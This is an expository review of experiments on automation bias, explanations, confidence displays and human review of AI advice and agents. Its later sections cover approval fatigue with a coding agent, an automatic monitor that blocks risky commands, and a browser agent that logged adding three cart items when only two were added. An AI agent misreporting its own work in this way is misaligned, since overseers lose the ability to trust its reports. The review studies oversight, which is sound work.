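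The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students did use them. They accepted 91% of correct advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. They rejected 64% of wrong advice when it was highly confident and 74% when it was less so. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice did not change significantly. They were more willing to agree with confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, and high transparency did not alter this.

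The labels could have helped more. Suppose a student is right 83% of the time without the aid, as in practice, and makes errors independently of it. When the two disagree, the aid is right about 65% of the time if its answer is labelled highly confident, and the student is right about 76% of the time if it is labelled somewhat confident. Students who followed the aid's highly confident answers and otherwise trusted their own judgement would have been right about 86.5% of the time, even with low transparency. Students who had the labels and low transparency moved in that direction, but not far enough, and were right about 83% of the time.

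An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, on pilots dealing with ice in flight, found that confidence information reduced automation bias. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in the pilots' task was right only 25% of the time, so always rejecting it was a good strategy, and some pilots did so. In their own experiment, such advice was right 60% of the time, so the same strategy would reject more good advice than bad.

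The most worrying errors in a highly reliable system are those it makes with high confidence. A stuck sensor can give a steady, plausible reading, and the confidence figure calculated from that reading may be high. Operators who see the high figure are then less likely to make the check that could have found the fault.

### Letting operators ask for more

Operators could also decide when to see more. A review of 14 studies, *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, reports a trend from fixed high transparency towards adaptive displays. Air traffic controllers had asked for a "Why?" button that they could ignore when busy.

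Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this with the vehicle task and an aid that was right 80% of the time. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, transparency was fixed at low on some missions and high on others, and participants could choose the level on the rest. The researchers had hoped that people who asked for information would study it more carefully.

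Students asked for high transparency on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, though asking added no waiting time. In the larger group, 21 students never asked for it and 12 always did. Letting students choose did not make them more accurate than giving them either fixed display.

In the smaller experiment, students asked for more explanations when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. How difficult a mission looks is a sensible guide to where people's own judgement may fail, but it is a poor way to tell where a machine has failed. If the machine makes a wrong recommendation on a mission that looks easy, people have no reason to ask for an explanation. Operators of highly reliable systems face many decisions in a row that look easy.

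Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve discrimination in either experiment, contrary to the group's earlier work. The group therefore pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. In the pooled data, high transparency improved discrimination, saved time and made people more willing to agree with the advice. Discrimination improved because people accepted correct advice more often, not because they rejected wrong advice more often. The pooled result is more convincing than that of any single experiment, but all six experiments used nearly the same task.

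The larger experiment suggests that people need practice to benefit from transparency. Students who had high transparency in their first block of 50 missions did no better than those who had low transparency, but in the third block, those with high transparency discriminated better and decided faster. Professionals who use a display every day may therefore gain more from it than students who use it for a single afternoon.

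### Explaining a ship's aid before the task

All these displays give reasons at the moment of decision. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also studied an explanation given beforehand. In an online simulation, 72 psychology students steered a ship to avoid another one approaching from the right. The usual rule is to turn right and pass behind it. An aid called Caskade sometimes recommended turning left, which broke the rule but could be safer. The researchers told students in advance that Caskade weighed safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation.

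Students followed 61% of Caskade's correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation for the increase. The comparison is weak because the earlier version of Caskade did not take the rules into account. The algorithm and the explanation changed together, so either could have caused the increase.

The paper also gives two figures for how often students in the earlier experiment followed left-turn advice, 48% and 63%. These may cover different sets of trials, but there is no increase over the 63% figure. According to the abstract, the explanation improved performance, but according to the general discussion, ships passed at much the same distance as before. There may be good reasons to explain the aid in advance, but this experiment adds little evidence for doing so.

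The students were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 72% of correct turn recommendations and 68% of wrong ones. The 68% was lower than the 85% in the earlier experiment, but each student received only four wrong recommendations.

In a second experiment, half of the 56 students saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. The ratings had no significant effect on compliance, safety or trust. All the students had received the advance explanation, so the experiment did not test the ratings without it.

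The ratings also understated how much less accurate Caskade was on difficult problems. It reported 75–80% confidence on easy problems, where it was never wrong, and 65–69% on difficult ones, where it was wrong 41% of the time. Students who ignored the ratings therefore lost less than they would have by ignoring accurate ones. Both groups already followed the aid less on difficult problems, perhaps because feedback after each trial had shown them where it failed.

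### The distance from highly reliable systems

The "highly reliable" aids in these experiments were wrong about once in ten decisions. A nuclear control room operator would consider such a system broken. Participants received feedback after every mission, and the researchers had told them what kinds of errors the aid made. Few operators learn so quickly whether a decision was right. Even with these advantages, Gegoff's participants missed about a third of the wrong recommendations from the 90% reliable aid.

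It is hard to predict how the results would change with a better system. People might look at the display even less and catch fewer errors. They might also make fewer needless overrides, which would affect the total more. Extrapolating from the experiments does not settle this, because someone who encounters an error about every ten minutes is doing a different job from someone who encounters one every few years.

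Most of the participants were students, who have less knowledge and perhaps less motivation than professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found the same weakness in research on how much of a task to automate, where only four of 18 studies used people other than students. An exception is *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Tatasciore and colleagues say that studies with experts have generally supported transparency, but they advise care where time is short, as in navigation.

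They add that professionals often do a different task from the students, who judged one recommendation at a time. Many operators watch automation that acts by itself and step in only if necessary. These operators have to notice that there is something to judge before an explanation can help.

Experiments with realistically reliable aids would also take very long. If an aid were wrong once in 1,000 missions, only about 11% of participants would encounter any errors in 120 missions. A participant would need about 12,000 missions to encounter 12 errors, which would take 250 hours at the pace of the 2023 experiment.

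Researchers could instead give each participant a long run of correct advice and then insert a single error. Each participant would then provide only one result, caught or missed, so the study would need about 330 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75% in the share who catch the error. That is feasible with students, but a nuclear plant doesn't have 660 licensed operators.

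## Experiments with recruiters, clinicians and other users of AI advice

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment with 181 recruiters, who are easier to enlist in studies than reactor operators. It concludes that an AI system can be too good, because people stop thinking when its advice is usually right. If so, explanations might help in highly reliable systems by getting people to check the advice again. The experiment supports the conclusion less firmly than the paper's title suggests, and later studies of explanations have had mixed results.

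### Recruiters with better and worse aids

The recruiters were freelancers with at least a year's experience, who charged about $40 an hour on average. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a right answer. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

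One group of recruiters had no AI aid. The other groups had an aid that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions said how accurate it was. The recruiters reviewed 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback. The table gives estimates for those 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters and between applications.

| Aid | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
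|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% aid made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% aid, but chance could easily explain the gap of one percentage point (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, but it was still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

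The difference in time was much clearer, but recruiters with the 85% aid spent about as long on each application as those with no aid, while those with the 75% aid took ten seconds longer. The less accurate aid seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better aid making them careless. Buijsman writes that recruiters also clicked less with the better aid, but that difference was not significant.

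Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the instructions described the two aids in different words. They said the 85% aid had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% aid had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did.

Collins also objects to the lesson people draw from the experiment. Recruiters whose aid was 85% accurate could have been right 85% of the time by accepting all its recommendations, but they overruled it so often that they were right about 74% of the time. For a simple prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive.

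In 100 applications, the 85% accurate aid is wrong about 15 times. Recruiters followed 74 of its recommendations and made 74 correct decisions, so they must have accepted about seven of the wrong recommendations and overruled about 18 of the right ones. Needless overrides therefore caused more than twice as many wrong decisions as missed errors did. The same calculation for the 75% accurate aid implies that recruiters caught about 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe because they were right only 72% of the time without help. These estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but they suggest that recruiters missed more of the better aid's errors.

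Of the aids in these experiments, the one that was always right comes closest to a highly reliable system. Its users read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases, yet they overruled about 15% of its recommendations. If operators overruled 15% of the correct decisions of a system that made 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, they would make 14,985 needless overrides to catch at most 100 errors. Experience did not prevent this among recruiters. The always-right aid raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by about 17 percentage points, but that of experienced recruiters by only 11. With the 75% aid, experienced recruiters seemed to gain more.

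### Why a sensible person stops checking

Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a mathematical model of how better advice could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a right decision has a payoff of 1. A person can either follow the machine or make an effort, which guarantees the right decision but reduces the payoff by *C*. The person makes the effort only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than *C*.

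Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the machine has a 25% chance of being wrong, the person checks and every decision is right. If it has a 15% chance, the person accepts its advice and 15% of decisions are wrong. The better machine leads to more errors, but the person is slightly better off, averaging 0.85 instead of 0.80 after the effort of checking is subtracted. This is a problem for the employer, who wants correct decisions and does not have to make the effort. In the full model, the machine's certainty varies from case to case, so people check some decisions and not others.

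In the model, results are worst at intermediate reliability, when a machine is good enough that people stop checking but still makes many mistakes. Results improve again as the machine gets more reliable. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the person never checks and only 0.1% of decisions are wrong.

The model also assumes that effort always leads to the right answer. Recruiters without an aid made an effort and were still wrong more than a quarter of the time. When people's own judgement is that poor, getting them to think harder may just lead them to override the AI more often.

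### Ignoring good advice

In other experiments, people seem to pay too little attention to AI. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. According to Buijsman, the AI was 86% accurate, but participants were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it. He says the AI's accuracy did not help because participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

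Those figures are inconsistent if the AI was right about 86% of the reviews that participants saw. If its errors were independent of theirs, participants who switched to its answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have improved from 55.5% to about 64% accuracy. If it was right about only half of those reviews, the same behaviour would have left them at 54.0%, almost exactly the reported result. Researchers often include extra wrong advice to have enough of it to study. If that happened here, 86% was the model's general accuracy, not the accuracy of the advice participants received, and it was reasonable for them to keep their own answers.

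There is better evidence that people respond weakly to accuracy figures. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Feedback on the model's performance had more effect. But even people who had seen the model make no errors still rejected 10–15% of its answers, much like the recruiters whose aid was always right.

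Scoring such experiments by appropriate reliance can also mislead. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, objects that someone may accept advice because they correctly judge that the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If the advice proves wrong, most researchers would call this over-reliance, even though accepting it was the best choice at the time. Another contributor compares this to betting at even odds that a die will land on one of four numbers, which is a good bet even if it loses.

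Operators of highly reliable systems also bet that the system is right whenever nothing suggests a fault. Telling them to be more vigilant does not improve that bet, but giving them information that differs depending on whether the system is right or wrong would.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a picture could supply that information. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

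For some cases the clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and for others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The biased model's heat maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the researchers wanted to know whether clinicians would take this as a warning.

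| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is possible, but the heat maps are unlikely to have undone most of the harm.

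A heat map is limited as a check because it shows where the model found something, but the clinician still has to decide whether the finding is pneumonia. If the marked area is plausible, the map gives little help with that decision, and if it is odd, the clinician may assume that the model has detected something subtle.

Even so, by these estimates, the AI without heat maps would improve doctors' overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased. Patients in the biased group would still be harmed, and an operator who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to look for that harm.

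### Explanations that people do not read

After many disappointing results, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) wrote that explanations had "rarely produced the expected benefits". One reason may be that people often do not read them.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a study they had planned as a comparison of explanation formats. Participants looked at data on university students and predicted which would drop out, then saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. Depending on the group, the AI gave no explanation, highlighted the important data, drew a bar chart or described the same information in a paragraph.

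The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who took this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

The participants seem to have read selectively, not just carelessly, since they took only about half as long over the final decision when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy also rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% afterwards, close to the AI's own 73%. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone who took the test, so the 87% probably overstates how often people skip explanations in general.

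A competent operator of a highly reliable system, however, agrees with nearly every decision. If the system makes a mistake that the operator would also have made, the operator will probably agree with the decision and skip the explanation that could reveal the mistake.

Explanations had more influence when the AI disagreed with participants. Those who saw a paragraph or a bar chart took longer and were more likely to change their minds. But people without experience of AI who saw the paragraph switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The paragraph persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI did better, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

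### Cheaper to check than to redo

Two papers from 2023 offered an account of when explanations work. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they gain from it. The researchers tested this in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

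An explanation that marked a route through a maze made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could solve it themselves. On hard mazes, it reduced the number of wrong AI answers people accepted, since following a marked route takes much less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to use helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for a correct one.

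Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations in earlier experiments had not done this, since they showed which factors the AI had weighed but not whether its conclusion was correct. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* adds that people may still defer to a system if its explanation takes too much work to verify in the time they have.

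An invented example shows how the two accounts fit together. Suppose an aid is wrong one time in five and each uncaught error wastes 100 units of effort or money. A check that catches every error is then worth an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units per answer.

Solving a hard maze from scratch takes 40 units of effort, so a sensible person accepts the aid's answer without checking it. If the aid marks its route, tracing it takes 5 units and reveals any wall in the way. Checking is then worth the effort, and the person catches the error.

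When an AI predicts whether a student will drop out, by contrast, the explanation might list poor second-semester grades and unpaid fees as the factors given most weight. Reading it also takes effort valued at 5, but the reader can confirm only the grades and fees, not whether the student will leave. If reading exposes one error in ten, it is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, so skipping it is sensible. Spillner's participants may have been making this calculation without knowing it.

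The explanation would be more useful if it contained a claim the reader could show to be false. If it mentioned unpaid fees but the student had paid that morning, an adviser with access to the accounts could reject the prediction. Operators who know the state of a plant or a patient can often make such checks, while participants in online experiments usually have only the data the AI has.

Being able to check an answer has less effect as errors become rarer. If the maze aid were wrong only once in 1,000 times, the loss from a wrong answer would have to exceed 5,000 to justify tracing the route. The loss could easily be that large for a missile battery or an airliner, but not for most job applications.

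### Picture puzzles and logic problems

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations on two tasks and found opposite results. In the visual task, people worked out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a written rationale.

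| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. An operator who feels surer after reading an explanation may therefore be no more likely to be right. Participants had read that the AI was about 76% accurate, so most would have done better by copying its answers.

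A second experiment gave 100 people harder puzzles, with AI advice that was right on six out of ten. Accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and adding information to the AI's bare answer did not change accuracy significantly. People who saw how probable the AI considered each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16% for people who saw a written rationale. That difference is large, but each group had only 20 people and the overall test narrowly missed significance.

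The other task used logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. Again, 20 people in each group received advice that was right 60% of the time.

| Information with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
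| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

When people saw the AI's explanations as well as its answers, they followed more of its right advice and corrected more of its wrong advice. Compared with seeing the answers alone, following more right advice added about 16 correct answers per 100 questions, and correcting more errors added eight. People's accuracy exceeded the AI's own 60%, which rarely happens in these studies.

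A likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A reader can check each step of the argument "every manager attended, and nobody who attended voted, so no manager voted" against the question, and would notice if the AI had treated "nobody who attended voted" as "nobody who voted was absent". A heat map over a picture puzzle has no steps to check. A written rationale for the puzzle does, but the reader has to match every phrase about rotation or shading with the right shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

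The experiments do not prove this. Different AI models produced the explanations for the two tasks, and the researchers did not measure how long it took to verify an explanation. The experts' explanations of the logic problems were also in words, yet they helped much less. Participants rated them as harder to understand, so the quality of an explanation may matter as much as the type of task. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

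### Putting the evidence within reach

If people need to verify an answer, it may be simpler to show them the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it takes to build one. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents the AI had relied on, then either use its verdict or say the claim needed more research.

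One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the level of certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but people who had an explanation opened fewer documents. This can be seen as more efficient, since they judged equally well with less reading. It is also a risk, because people can use an explanation in place of the evidence it describes. If the explanation is wrong in a way that only the documents would reveal, people who don't open them will miss the error.

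Ease of access seems to have mattered a good deal. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside websites 10–28% of the time. In this study, the documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The task was also short and its purpose was to judge the AI, so that share would probably be lower in a job where the AI gives hundreds of correct verdicts a day.

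Evidence also avoids part of the problem of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and usefulness. Faithfulness matters less when the reader can check the answer directly. A marked route out of a maze is correct if it reaches the exit, however the computer found it. But an engineer who wants to know why the system failed last week needs a faithful account, because a plausible but invented reason would lead to the wrong repair.

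In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts verify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of explaining them after the fact. That would suit the approval of a new system, but it does not help an operator faced with a decision whose outcome nobody knows yet.

### Arguments for and against instead of a recommendation

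Another way to keep people thinking is to withhold the answer. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) studied chatbots that gave people instructions for solving a problem, the answer, or both. With instructions alone, people have to work out the answer themselves. A related design, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user.

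Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested evaluative AI with 450 people who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network and chose which provision of German law each post broke. One group saw a single recommended provision with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third worked without AI. Each person with AI help dealt with one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong.

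| | One recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Seeing both sides made people much better at resisting wrong advice, even though the AI gave the wrong provision the stronger arguments. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close to the right one, which is encouraging because operators are most likely to miss plausible errors. When the wrong provision was legally irrelevant, people often noticed without help.

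The value of showing both sides depends on how often the AI is wrong. People who saw both sides were 4.7 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, a difference that may be due to chance. If it is real, showing both sides gives better results only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If the AI made 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, showing both sides would prevent 28 mistakes, cause about 4,700, and add half a minute to each decision. The designers of a highly reliable system would therefore have to reserve it for the few decisions the AI is most likely to get wrong.

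### Finding the cases where a person can help

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to identify such cases. They gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, questions that ranged from science and reading comprehension to detecting deception. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time.

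On only 8.9% of the questions were people right and the AI wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The researchers chose between the answers using the AI's and people's confidence, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so they could not use its confidence to tell where it needed help.

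For the questions on which the AI was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The clearest improvement was on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which was not statistically significant.

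## Human review of AI agents that act on their own

The people in these experiments judged one answer at a time. An AI agent works through a whole task by itself, using tools to search websites, run code or send messages, and may take hundreds of actions before it finishes. The user gives it an instruction and can then accept, correct or stop what it does while it works. This makes the user an operator, usually with no training for the job.

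Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people do this job with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. A task goes through four stages:

1. The agent proposes a plan, which the user can edit.
2. The agent carries out the plan. The screen shows a trace, a running record that describes each action and the reason for it, with summaries and screenshots.
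3. Before an irreversible action, such as a payment, the agent stops and asks for approval.
4. The agent gives its answer and a summary of what it did.

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) gives rail signallers almost no reasons for its decisions, and the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS gives pilots none. AI agents give users a reason for nearly every click, but they are still not easy to supervise, so operators need more than explanations.

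### How often people approve

The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

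That figure does not prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. An experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment gives better evidence. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

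The testers had no code of their own to protect, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, a reviewer who misses six out of seven clearly dangerous commands provides little protection.

Anthropic ran the experiment to compare human review with auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People rejected only six of the 116 that it allowed, so having them approve every command as a backup would have stopped very few more.

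In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and did not report in the announcement how many safe commands auto mode blocked. Since nearly all commands are safe, needless blocks could outnumber justified ones, though a block does little harm if the agent finds another way to do the work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

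Users are much less compliant when Claude Code presents plans, rejecting 39% of them. They can compare a plan with what they want, which they know better than the agent does, and they see it before the agent has done any work. A rejection suggests that they read the plan, though not necessarily that they found a mistake, since they may have changed their minds.

Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users.

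Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who switch off approval requests have to interrupt if they want to object, so some interruptions may replace rejections. In 32% of cases people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many errors either group missed, so it cannot show which way of supervising works better.

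### An order for three items

In the first of three Microsoft studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. All were familiar with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI before. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online shopping cart.

One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Anyone who checked the cart could have found the error in seconds, but there was no sign of it in the log.

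This was the only wrong result in nine completed pizza orders. In the other tasks, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers were wrong, as were ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

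Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer and checked further only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway, which resembles the strong form of automation bias.

### Reasonable methods with wrong results

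If a trace is too long, an obvious remedy is to summarise it. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether an agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A citation summary described the answer and the process in a short text linked to screenshots.
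- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's method seemed reasonable or logical. The method may well have been reasonable, but the agent had carried it out badly. Suppose someone wants the cheapest train fare for Friday. A flowchart that reads "open timetable, search fares, pick the lowest" looks the same whether the agent searched for Friday or Thursday. Showing the requirement "fares are for Friday" directs the user to check the date.

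This comparison is weak because each summary came with different tasks, and the percentages for wrong answers represent just 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The specification also took the longest. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Some found a list of requirements hard to interpret without knowing how the agent had reached its answer.

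For the third study, the researchers therefore put the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
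|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People took less time to find an error (−0.65, a medium effect), their overall accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and their confidence in missed errors rose (0.85, a large effect).

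The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer needless rejections. People found no more errors with the new display than with the old one. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than those who accepted a right one, so an organisation could have sent low-confidence acceptances to a second reviewer. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a wrong answer.

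The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent wrote in its trace that it was met, even if the agent was wrong. A participant could easily mistake a tick for an independent check.

All three studies are small. The second and third used agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-5, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer agents. Participants in the third study could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, because people who redo a task depend less on how the screen presents the agent's work. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

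### Fluent accounts that are false

People wrote the summaries in the Microsoft studies, but a commercial product would probably use a language model, which could introduce its own errors. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this arrangement using data on German electricity demand. One program estimated demand and adjusted generation, and a language model wrote a sentence explaining each adjustment to the operator. The researchers tried three language models and did not test any people.

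The researchers added 600 megawatts to the true demand for ten hourly readings in a row, as a faulty meter might. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 1% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations written during this period mentioned anything unusual. In one case, the reading was 52,780 megawatts when true demand was 52,180, and the explanation described the increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand.

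That explanation was faithful to the program, which had responded to a high reading, but it was false about the grid. The language model received only one step at a time and had no second meter to compare, so it had little chance of detecting the fault. Raval and colleagues did not test whether a simple alarm would have detected it, and the false readings were only about one and a half times the program's usual error. The result shows that operators cannot treat a normal-sounding explanation as evidence that the sensors are working, but it does not show that language models generally fail to detect bad data.

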